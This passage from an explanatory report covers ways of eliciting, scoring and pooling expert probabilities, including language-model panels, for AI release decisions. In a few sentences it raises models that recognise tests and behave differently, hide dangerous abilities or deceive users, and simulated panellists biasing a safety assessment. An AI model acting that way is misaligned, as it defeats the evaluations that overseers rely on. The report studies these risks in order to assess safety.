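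The weights are also noisy. Bolger and Rowe, whose criticism appears in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, but studies often have 10 to 20 seed questions. Calleo notes that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent, although they often have a common cause. In his simulations, this dependence made the standard test reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

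If the 20 questions in the example counted as only 10, a simple correction would halve each T. The engineer's calibration score would rise from 0.026 to 0.20 and her weight from 5% to 28%, without any change in her answers.

Performance weights seem most useful when some experts may be very bad. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to a pool of language models and found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong. Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the pool contained unreliable models.

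Good seed questions are hard to find in AI safety. Published benchmark scores are no use, because the experts have probably seen them. Unpublished test results from older models would be better, as would the number of incidents a company recorded after an earlier release. But many of these answers, like those to the tournament's AI questions, depend on how fast AI is improving, so they wouldn't be independent. Experts who are good at predicting coding scores may also not be good at predicting whether a model will deceive its users.

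### Asking experts how much they have seen

An analyst can also weight experts by how much evidence they have. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash, 2014) shows how to find this out with a second question. The analyst asks for the probability that the agent will fail one task, and then for the probability that two tasks will have the same result. An expert who is certain that the failure rate is 0.10 should put the probability of matching results at 0.10² + 0.90², or 0.82. An expert who also estimates 0.10 but is unsure of the rate should give a higher figure, because the first result is then evidence about the second.

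Under the Beta–Binomial model from the first section, an answer of 0.838 corresponds to a belief based on 9 imagined tasks, and an answer of 0.8218 to one based on 99. The second expert should therefore count for much more. This weighting assumes that the experts share a starting belief and have seen separate evidence, but two employees of the same company have probably watched many of the same tests. It also depends on very precise answers, and few people could tell 0.838 from 0.822.

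### Predicting a model's test results

Asking experts to predict the results of tests that nobody has run yet avoids one problem with seed questions, since no expert can have looked up the answers. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes "prediction evaluations", in which someone forecasts how a model will behave in a set of tests and is scored once the results are in.

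In his main example, a developer needs a regulator's permission to release a model and submits its own test results. The regulator builds a second set of tests on the same kind of task, perhaps with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer in detail. The developer's staff then predict whether the model will succeed at each test, in a controlled setting where they can't run the tests. If they do little better than chance, they probably don't understand how their results carry over to new situations, and the regulator has reason to doubt their other claims about safety. The regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release until the predictions improve.

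Chan's example uses yes-or-no predictions, but probabilities would give the regulator more information. Suppose the developer gives a probability of 0.05 that the model will misbehave in each of 20 tests for harmful behaviour. A control group, which knows only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, gives 0.20. The model misbehaves in four tests. The developer's average Brier score is 0.18 and the control group's is 0.16. The gap is wider on the logarithmic score, at 0.64 to 0.50. Lower scores are better on both measures, so the developer did worse than the control group despite knowing much more about the model.

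If 0.05 were right and the tests were independent, four or more failures would occur only about 1.6% of the time. But tests of a single model are rarely independent, so one bad round could still be bad luck, and the regulator would learn more by repeating the exercise. After five releases it would have 100 predictions from the same developer. It could then see whether the staff regularly expect too little misbehaviour, and take that into account when considering their next safety estimate. The control group is essential because a developer could score well just by knowing how often models usually pass.

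Chan points out that if regulators punished underestimates of danger more heavily because they do more harm, developers would have an incentive to exaggerate the danger. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction. A simpler solution is to keep a proper scoring rule for the predictions and be more cautious when deciding whether to release the system.

Chan is unsure whether the idea is worth the effort, since a company could run the additional tests instead of predicting their results. He may be right about behaviour that is easy to test. The case for prediction is stronger where tests can't cover everything users will do, because the regulator then has to rely on the developer's judgement. Even so, the regulator could learn little from a good record on ordinary tests if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

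### Questions that may never resolve

Scoring rules require a known outcome, and some safety claims may never have one. If a company decides not to release a model, nobody will find out how much harm it would have done. Several methods avoid this problem by scoring experts against each other.

Reciprocal scoring, the method from the 2022 tournament, usually scores forecasters on how closely they predict the median forecast of other skilled people. If a forecaster expects the others to be honest and well informed, her best prediction of their median is her own estimate of the truth. This no longer holds when she thinks she knows something they don't. Suppose the critic believes the probability is 0.40 but expects the others' median to be 0.10. If he is right about the median, his squared-error penalty would be 0.09 for reporting his belief and zero for reporting 0.10. The method therefore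 discourages informed dissent, which is what a safety assessment most needs.

Peer prediction uses one expert's report to forecast another's. Suppose 30% of models have a certain hidden flaw, and two auditors inspect a model separately. Each has an 80% chance of seeing a warning sign if the flaw is there and a 20% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, an auditor who sees a warning should give a probability of 0.58 that the other has seen one too, and an auditor who sees nothing should give 0.26. The organiser asks each auditor only whether they saw a warning, converts the answer into the matching forecast, and uses the Brier score to score that forecast against the other auditor's report.

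An auditor does best by being honest if the other auditor is honest. Someone who saw a warning expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting it and 0.35 for hiding it. But if both auditors always report that they saw nothing, each receives a penalty of only 0.07. They would therefore do better by agreeing to hide warnings than by telling the truth, and two auditors who depend on the same developer for work might not need to discuss it. The organiser also has to know the 30%, 80% and 20% in advance, and the auditors have to accept these figures, which is difficult for a new kind of flaw.

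The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know these numbers. Respondents give their own answer and predict everyone else's. The scoring favours answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose that 40% of experts say that a model is hiding a dangerous ability. Those who say yes predict that 35% of the group will agree with them, and those who say no predict that 20% will say yes. The geometric mean of these predictions is 25% for yes and 74% for no. A yes earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and a no earns ln(0.60/0.74), or about −0.20. Respondents earn further points for accurate predictions.

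The incentive works because people who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than other people do. Those who believe the answer is yes therefore expect the group to underestimate the number of yes answers. The proof assumes many respondents who start from the same prior and treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. A panel of 16 employees is small for this. The score rewards sincerity, so a group that sincerely shares a mistaken belief will still score well.

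Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, accept that these methods can produce honest answers in most settings, but show that honest probabilities may fail to combine what people know. In a version of their example, a model's strange behaviour has three possible explanations, each with a probability of one third. One expert has privately ruled out the second explanation and another has ruled out the third. Both honestly give the first explanation a probability of 0.5, although together they have proved it. Showing them each other's numbers may not help, because they can't tell whether they have ruled out the same explanation. They stay at 0.5 if they assume they have, go to 1 if they assume they haven't, and reach 0.69 under one intermediate assumption. They need to tell each other what they know, which is a good argument for the discussion step in IDEA.

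### Language models as expert panels

All these methods depend on people who are expensive and hard to find. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drawing on a workshop of 22 specialists, that experts who understand both AI development and a field such as cybersecurity are particularly rare. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace human experts. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and had each produce an estimate with reasons. Another copy summarised the answers anonymously, and the five then revised their estimates. One run that replicated a study of human experts cost $1.69 and took five minutes.

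Lorenz and Fritz checked the panels against known answers from three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's success rate at a time and had the panel estimate it, in a single round, from the other agents' results. This is close to a prediction evaluation. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, the correlation between estimates and true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models did much worse when they had to recall the scores on one benchmark without seeing the other agents' results, so memory alone doesn't explain their accuracy.

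On one benchmark, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A company's newest model is usually in this position when the company decides whether to release it. The panellists were also overconfident if their "plausibility ranges" are read as firm limits, because the ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

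The model panels' agreement with human experts was mixed. Two human panels had earlier estimated how likely someone was to succeed in building malware with help from AI models of varying ability, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5.0 points of the first human panel, and the Opus panel was within 12.8. Close agreement with one human panel is only modest support for a model panel's estimates, because another human panel may give different ones. On sea-level rise, the two model panels predicted that melting ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres by 2050 in a high-warming scenario, roughly half the human median of 120.

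The most serious objection is that five copies of one model share that model's errors. In a rerun of a ransomware study with nine human experts, first-round answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model, and by 4.8 between models given the same role. Feedback reduced the difference within each model's panel to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. If the correlation between the copies' errors were 0.9, five copies would be worth about 1.1 independent experts under the earlier formula, even if their answers all agreed.

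In the same rerun, feedback clearly made one estimate worse. The panellists had to estimate the average ransom from victims who pay, and the briefing gave a starting figure of $550,000. Four of the five Opus panellists misread the question and multiplied this figure by the 30% of victims who pay, to get $165,000. The fifth read it correctly and answered $575,000, but cut this to $275,000 in the second round on the grounds that it was an outlier. When the researchers reworded the question, all five started near $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the differences between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

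Using models from several companies would help reduce shared mistakes, though models trained on similar text may still have some in common. Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the simulated panellists are the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A model that can recognise a safety assessment could, in principle, bias its estimates as a panellist as well as its own test results. The researchers recommend combining simulated panels with human experts, who would also have more credibility with policymakers.

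## How should several experts' probabilities be merged into one?

A panel of people or language models gives the analyst several probabilities, but the analyst usually needs one. In the running example, the engineer, the outside evaluator and the academic critic gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40 that the agent is harmful. The two most common ways of averaging these numbers give 0.173 and 0.103. After 3,000 clean test tasks, the probability is still just above the company's release threshold of 0.01 with one method and well below it with the other, so the choice of method would decide whether the agent is released.

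Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the right formula for merging probabilities depends on what the pooled number is for and on what the experts know. A company may want a fair compromise between people who will keep their own opinions, or it may want the best estimate that their combined knowledge supports. The right formula for the best estimate depends heavily on whether the experts have seen the same evidence.

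### Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

with weights that sum to 1. The weights could reflect past performance, as in Cooke's method. With equal weights, the three experts' pool is 0.52/3, or 0.173. Most of this comes from the critic. If the engineer said 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the pool would fall only to 0.167.

Dietrich and List accept the linear pool as a fair compromise but not as a best estimate. However, Tammet and colleagues describe it as exactly right when the experts' numbers apply to alternative cases. Suppose the company hasn't decided which of two versions of the agent to release. One specialist gives the first version a 0.02 probability of being harmful, and another gives the second version 0.40. If the two versions are equally likely to be released, the probability that the released agent is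 harmful is 0.21.

The three experts in the running example are all assessing the same agent. Averaging their probabilities would still be right if exactly one of them understood the agent and each was equally likely to be that person, but more likely they all know something about it.

### Averaging the log-odds

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ)).

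The experts' log-odds are −3.89, −2.20 and −0.41. Their average is −2.16, which converts back to a probability of 0.103. With more than two possible outcomes, the analyst takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to 1. As *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains, this means the logarithmic pool's probabilities always sum to 1, even if an expert carelessly gives probabilities that don't, whereas the linear pool's usually won't in that case.

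According to Tammet and colleagues, the logarithmic pool is right when the experts' reports repeat the same evidence. If two evaluators read the same test report and both say 0.10, the merged probability should stay at 0.10. In another of their examples, two test runs of 20 tasks each have 12 and 18 failures. If each run is used to update the same flat prior over the failure rate, the logarithmic pool of the two resulting distributions is the one that a single run with 15 failures in 20 would produce. If the runs used different tasks, the merged distribution should instead reflect 30 failures in 40, which is the same failure rate but supports a more certain estimate.

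The main danger of the logarithmic pool is its sensitivity to extreme answers. If the engineer said 0.0001, the pooled probability would fall from 0.103 to 0.019, and if she said zero, it would be zero whatever her colleagues thought. Someone who owns shares in the company could therefore have a large effect on the result. Setting a minimum, such as 0.001, before anyone answers would limit this.

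*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) links each pool to a scoring rule from the first section, the linear pool to the Brier score and the logarithmic pool to the logarithmic score. Under its matching rule, each pool is guaranteed to score better than the experts do on average, by the same amount whether the claim turns out to be true or false. For the three experts, the linear pool's Brier penalty is 0.027 below their average penalty, and the logarithmic pool's advantage on the logarithmic score is about 0.10. The pool will therefore beat an expert picked at random, on average, but not necessarily the best expert.

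Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of scoring rule as a value judgement. Under the logarithmic score, 0.01 and 0.001 are very different forecasts, while under the Brier score they are nearly the same. That difference matters to a company with a release threshold of 0.01, which is a modest argument for the logarithmic pool.

### Multiplying the odds

Both averages lose information when the experts have separate evidence. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, one model examines an image and another examines the accompanying text. Both start from a probability of 0.5 and arrive at 0.8. Because each has found independent support for the same answer, the combined probability should be 0.94, but either average would give 0.8.

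The correct rule in this situation multiplies the experts' odds and divides out the extra copies of their shared prior:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / o₀ⁿ⁻¹,

where o₀ is the prior odds. Each expert's odds already include the prior, so the product of three experts' odds includes it three times and the analyst has to remove two copies. The result is the same as starting with the prior and multiplying by the Bayes factor of each expert's private evidence. The rule assumes that the experts are calibrated, that they started from the same prior, and that their evidence is independent once the truth of the claim is given.

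The merged probability can be much higher than any single expert's. Suppose three experts all started at 0.02 and, after seeing separate evidence, now say 0.10. Each expert's evidence has a Bayes factor of about 5.4, and together these raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.77.

The result also depends heavily on the shared prior, as the pool of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40 shows:

| Shared prior | Pooled probability |
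|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.024 |
| 0.50 | 0.0015 |

If everyone started at 0.01, even the engineer's 0.02 suggests danger, because something she saw doubled her estimate. But if they all started at 0.50, even the critic's 0.40 is mildly reassuring. An analyst can't use this rule without knowing what the experts believed before they looked at the agent, and real experts may not have started with the same prior.

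Counting shared evidence more than once is an even more serious risk. With a shared prior of 0.10, the company should multiply the pooled odds by the Bayes factor for the clean test once, which gives a probability of about 1 in 165. If all three experts update on the same test before the analyst multiplies their odds, the test counts three times and the probability falls to about 1 in 66,000.

Overlap like this may be common. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked seven language models to forecast 104 football matches and found an average correlation of 0.943 between their probabilities. Good forecasters with separate information would also agree somewhat, but a correlation this high suggests that multiplying the seven models' odds would count much of the same evidence seven times.

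### Extremising

Most experts share some of their evidence but not all of it. Extremising is a compromise for this situation. The analyst averages the log-odds, then pushes the average further from a starting point:

pooled log-odds = ℓ₀ + γ(ℓ̄ − ℓ₀),

where ℓ̄ is the experts' average log-odds and ℓ₀ is the log-odds of the prior. If the factor γ is 1, the result is the logarithmic pool. If γ equals the number of experts, it is the same as multiplying the odds with the prior divided out. The less the experts' information overlaps, the larger γ should be, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains.

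*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates this with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone who sees it land heads once should give a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads. If two experts have each seen a different toss land heads, together they have seen two heads, and the merged probability should be 3/4. If they saw the same toss, it should stay at 2/3.

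Multiplying the odds would give 0.8 for the two separate tosses, which is too high. Both tosses depend on the coin's unknown bias, so they aren't independent given the result of the next toss. The correct γ is about 1.6, not 2. A similar problem arises when two evaluators each test a different sample of an agent's work, because the agent's unknown failure rate affects both samples.

Many formulas set ℓ₀ to zero, which assumes a prior of one half, a poor assumption for rare harms. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) points out that the prior determines whether extremising should raise or lower the average, and gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. Forecasters there who say 30% have seen signs of rain, so extremising should raise their average. With γ at 1.73, extremising lowers the three experts' pooled probability from 0.103 to 0.023 if the prior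 is one half, but raises it to 0.169 if the prior is 0.05.

The evidence for extremising is mixed. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, in its model, an average of forecasts is more likely than not to need extremising if some forecasters have more information than others, but it also shows that extremising can make the average worse. A forum post, *Aggregating forecasts*, reports an estimate that the best factor γ lies between 1.161 and 3.921. With a starting point of one half, that range would put the three experts' pool between 0.075 and 0.0002. A company could estimate γ from its own past forecasts, but only if it had many on similar questions with known answers.

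Recent results for language models favour simple averaging. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1. Averaging ten runs of the system improved its Brier score by 6.57%, while extremising its forecasts by a fixed factor of 1.73 worsened the score by 1.68%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also reports a clear gain from averaging ten forecasts by another system, from 0.1182 to 0.1140 on a measure where lower is better. Leaving out the most extreme forecasts before averaging gave almost the same result, 0.1142. Repeated runs of one system mostly share their evidence, so there is little reason to extremise their forecasts. The same is probably true of colleagues who have watched the same tests.

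### What the wrong rule costs

To compare the rules, Tammet and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions in each of several situations where they knew the correct probability. They measured how much worse each rule did than the correct probability on the logarithmic score, in bits per question:

| How the two reports are related | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
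| They describe alternative cases | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| They come from independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| They come from independent evidence, but each expert doubles the log-odds through overconfidence | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

Over ten bets, these losses would leave a gambler who relied on the linear pool when the evidence was independent with about half as much money as one who knew the correct probabilities. The logarithmic pool is never the worst of the three, and its largest loss is smaller than either of the others'. It is therefore a reasonable default when the analyst doesn't know how the experts' evidence is related, although the simulations used only two experts and a few simple situations.

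No single γ fully corrected for partly shared evidence. When each report combined one shared observation with one private one, even the best γ left a loss of 0.044 bits. The right adjustment depends on what each expert has seen, which differs from question to question. Asking the experts to list their evidence may therefore help more than fine-tuning the formula.

The choice of rule matters most for decisions with a low or high probability threshold. With two experts, the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and multiplication of the odds always give probabilities on the same side of 0.5, but they can easily fall on opposite sides of a 0.01 threshold. Counting only how often each rule picks the more likely answer would therefore miss the differences that matter for a release decision.

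### Why no rule has every desirable property

Another way to choose a rule is to list the properties that it should have. Dietrich and List discuss four:

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: if all the experts agree, the pool agrees with them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Event-wise independence: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event | Yes | No | No |
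| External Bayesianity: if everyone learns the same thing, updating before or after pooling gives the same answer | No | Yes | No |
| Individualwise Bayesianity: if one expert learns something, updating that expert before pooling or the pool afterwards gives the same answer | No | No | Yes |

The clean test shows why external Bayesianity matters:

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
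|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.0103 | 0.0129 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |

The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the experts update before or after pooling, because the test subtracts 3.00 from every expert's log-odds and so from their average. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that this works if the weights sum to 1. Extremising breaks that condition. With γ at 1.73 and a starting point of one half, the result is 0.0012 if the analyst extremises before updating and 0.00013 if the experts update first, because extremising then multiplies the test's effect on the log-odds by 1.73.

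The linear pool's two answers differ because pooling first changes the experts' weights. The engineer had given a clean result a probability of 0.98, and the critic only 0.62. If the analyst pools first and then updates, the critic's weight falls from 33% to 25% because he predicted the result less well. If the experts update first, his weight stays at 33%. With 3,100 clean tasks instead of 3,000, pooling first would give 0.0093 and updating first would give 0.0117, on opposite sides of the release threshold. A company could get the answer it wanted by choosing when to show the experts its test results. Fixing the order in advance prevents this.

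The logarithmic pool is open to a different kind of manipulation, because it lacks event-wise independence. Suppose two experts both give a probability of 0.40 that an agent will do harm. One gives 0.39 to a data leak and 0.01 to deleted files, and the other gives the reverse. If the analyst asks only about harm, the logarithmic pool is 0.40. If the analyst pools the two kinds of harm as separate outcomes and adds the results, it is 0.17. The linear pool gives 0.40 either way. An analyst who uses the logarithmic pool should therefore fix the list of outcomes before seeing any answers.

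The linear pool can make failures dependent even when every expert considers them independent. Suppose one expert gives each of two safeguards a 0.10 chance of failing, another gives each 0.50, and both consider the failures independent. The linear pool puts the chance of each failure at 0.30 and the chance of both at 0.13, whereas independence would give 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. The logarithmic pool keeps the failures independent, a property that *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) calls factorization preservation. The linear pool's answer makes sense if one expert is right and nobody knows which, because the failure of one safeguard makes the pessimist more likely to be right, and the other safeguard therefore more likely to fail.

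No rule can have all four properties, except in some trivial cases. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that when there are more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule with both unanimity and event-wise independence. It lacks external Bayesianity unless one expert has all the weight. The two Bayesian properties also conflict. If three experts all update on a test with a Bayes factor of 0.05, external Bayesianity requires multiplying the pool's odds by 0.05, while individualwise Bayesianity requires multiplying them by 0.05³. Multiplying by 0.05 is right if the experts all saw the same test, and 0.05³ is right if they saw three separate tests with the same result.

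Some statisticians think these conflicts matter less than they seem to. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* cites Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, who argued that a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. This is reasonable if the number is only a summary. But a company that updates the number on a test result and compares it with a threshold is using it as a belief, so inconsistencies can change its decision. External Bayesianity seems the most useful property for that purpose, and it favours the logarithmic pool with a minimum on very low answers.

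### Reporting Belief and Plausibility

All these rules start from a single probability for each expert. Lohn, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that one number mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Since a third of the visible faces have a star, someone might put the probability of rolling one at 1/3. But only one of the six faces is certain to have a star, and as many as four could. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. He calls 4/6 the Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance.

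Under this approach, each expert divides a total of 1 between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for combining uncertain evidence. In Lohn's example, expert A is 0.15 certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 0.20 certain. Suppose first that they have no ignorance, so that A is 0.85 certain that there will be no catastrophe and B is 0.80 certain. Multiplying their numbers gives

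- agreement on a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- agreement on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Plausibility is also 0.042 because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 and raises Plausibility to 0.32.

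Lohn also works out what happens if the rest of each expert's total is ignorance, and if the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance:

| What the experts' remaining 0.85 and 0.80 mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
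| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two opening numbers can produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Part of this range is useful because it shows how much the result depends on what the experts meant. Lohn notes that the sceptical and concerned groups from the 2023 study, who gave probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25, could in principle share a Belief of 0.0005 in a catastrophe and differ only in how strong they thought the evidence against it was. But the choice between Dempster's and Yager's rules also affects the result, and Lohn concedes that having several techniques with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming.

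Dempster's rule can give implausible results when experts strongly disagree, a problem the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised in the 1980s. Suppose a model gives a false answer. One expert is 0.99 certain that it was lying and 0.01 certain that the question contained a typing error. Another is 0.99 certain that the model lacked the relevant knowledge and 0.01 certain of the typing error. Under Dempster's rule, the typing error becomes certain because it is the only explanation both experts considered possible, even though both thought it very unlikely. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same result, so the problem isn't unique to Dempster–Shafer theory. Yager's rule avoids it by assigning almost all the weight to ignorance.

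The method also depends on a prior. When the experts assign no weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule is the same as multiplying their odds with a shared prior of one half. If experts A and B had both started at 0.05, the correct combined probability would be 0.46, not 0.042. Both rules also assume independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of the logarithmic pool. He says its external Bayesianity means the order in which an analyst combines the experts doesn't matter, but Dietrich and List use the term to mean that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter.

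A company still has to turn the two numbers into a decision. If Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997, a threshold of 0.01 lies between them. Two formulas for converting these figures to a probability give different answers, and neither is obviously right. Lohn's formula leaves out the ignorance and gives 0.25. Another standard formula, which Tammet and colleagues describe, splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes and gives 0.499.

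Lohn accepts that his method doesn't solve the basic difficulty that experts have to put numbers on things nobody knows. They may also be less accurate with his method than with probabilities, which they have had more practice giving. He thinks they could instead be more accurate, because judging how reliable a witness is can be easier than judging whether the testimony is true. There have been no AI catastrophes to check the numbers against, and Lohn's main aim is clearer communication rather than accuracy. His simplest recommendation is to keep asking experts for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. A company could do this without adopting any of the combination rules.

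### Showing the spread

A pooled number can also hide how much the experts disagree. The two groups in the 2023 study had typical probabilities of 0.25 and 0.001. The linear pool of these is 0.126 and the logarithmic pool is 0.018. The sevenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of formula, and neither result is close to what the typical member of either group believed.

A pooled probability doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In the running example, if all three experts had said 0.103, their logarithmic pool would be the same as the actual one and would also fall to 0.0057 after the clean test. All three would then support release at a threshold of 0.01. The actual critic is still at 0.032 after the test and would oppose release. If his estimate comes from having seen a similar agent fail, the company needs to know that before it decides, but it would have no reason to ask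 if it saw only the pooled probability. A prediction market's price has the same limitation, since it also pools many people's beliefs.

Publishing every estimate has drawbacks. A manager who sees three numbers can pick the most convenient, and the company still needs a rule for making a decision. Naming the pooling rule and the threshold before anyone answers would solve most of this. A narrow spread can also be falsely reassuring, as when copies of a language model came to agree with each other but still differed from another company's model. Because a pooled number alone would hide this problem just as well, the better remedy is to state what evidence the experts shared. The company could report all of this in one line: 0.0057 by logarithmic pool, from individual estimates of 0.0010, 0.0055 and 0.032, all updated on the same 3,000 tasks.

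## How far can a test result move a belief about safety?

The 3,000 clean test tasks cut each of the three experts' odds that the agent is harmful by a factor of about twenty. That factor depends on the failure rate in the claim, 1 in every 1,000 tasks, and would be far smaller for a rarer failure.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose the claim is that the agent fails in a fraction r of its tasks, and the alternative is still that it never fails. The Bayes factor of n clean, independent tasks is then the probability that a harmful agent gets through all of them,

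(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nr),

where nr is the number of failures a harmful agent would be expected to produce in the test. With a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 tasks, nr is 3, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, which counts 20 to 1 against the claim.

| Failure rate in the claim | Incidents per day at a million tasks | Weight of 3,000 clean tasks against the claim | Clean tasks needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 12 trillion to 1 | 300 |
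| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 to 1 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1.35 to 1 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.03 to 1 | 300,000 |

An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks would still cause ten incidents a day. If the outside evaluator gave a probability of 0.10 to the agent failing at that rate, the 3,000 clean tasks would lower it only to 0.097. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 against that failure rate would take 300,000 clean tests, about as many tasks as customers would run in the first seven hours after release.

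The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the failure rate. With no failures in n independent tasks, a tester can rule out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 tasks without a failure rule out rates much above 1 in 1,000. Developers could report this limit without further testing, but few give readers enough information to calculate it. Kaur examined nine safety documents from leading developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Benchmark research has a similar problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

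### The evidential ceiling

In a July 2026 paper, Kaur uses this arithmetic to work out what a developer can claim before it runs a test. Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds under a fixed testing budget. A reassuring result reaches the ceiling when the developer runs every test the budget allows and sees no failures. Marking the same results again or summarising them differently can't raise the ceiling, because it adds no information about the model.

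Kaur compares a failure rate of r with a rate half as large, so the Bayes factor of a clean result is

[(1 − r)/(1 − r/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−nr/2).

The exponent is half what it was when the alternative was an agent that never fails, so the developer needs twice as many tests for the same shift. These are Kaur's figures for the number of clean tests required:

| Shift in the odds | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
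|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The shift a company needs depends on its prior odds and on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a harmful agent is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the company should release once the odds of harm fall to 1/L. The release threshold in the running example, a 0.01 probability of harm, corresponds to L = 99. The evaluator, who starts at odds of 0.111, therefore needs a shift of 11 to 1, and the critic needs 66 to 1.

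Kaur then applied the formulas to eight published test suites, first calculating how often each would detect the difference between a model that fails in 1% of cases and one that fails in 0.5%. The results ranged from 14.9% for the smallest suite, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the largest, with 2,100. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. The suites are better at checking a single model for common failures. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, seven of the eight would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time. But a model that fails in 1 in 1,000 cases would get through the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, without a failure 59.4% of the time.

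This audit is less empirical than it sounds. It uses only the number of prompts in each suite, and Kaur assumed the same failure rates for every suite. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges all this and says the figures don't rank the suites by quality.

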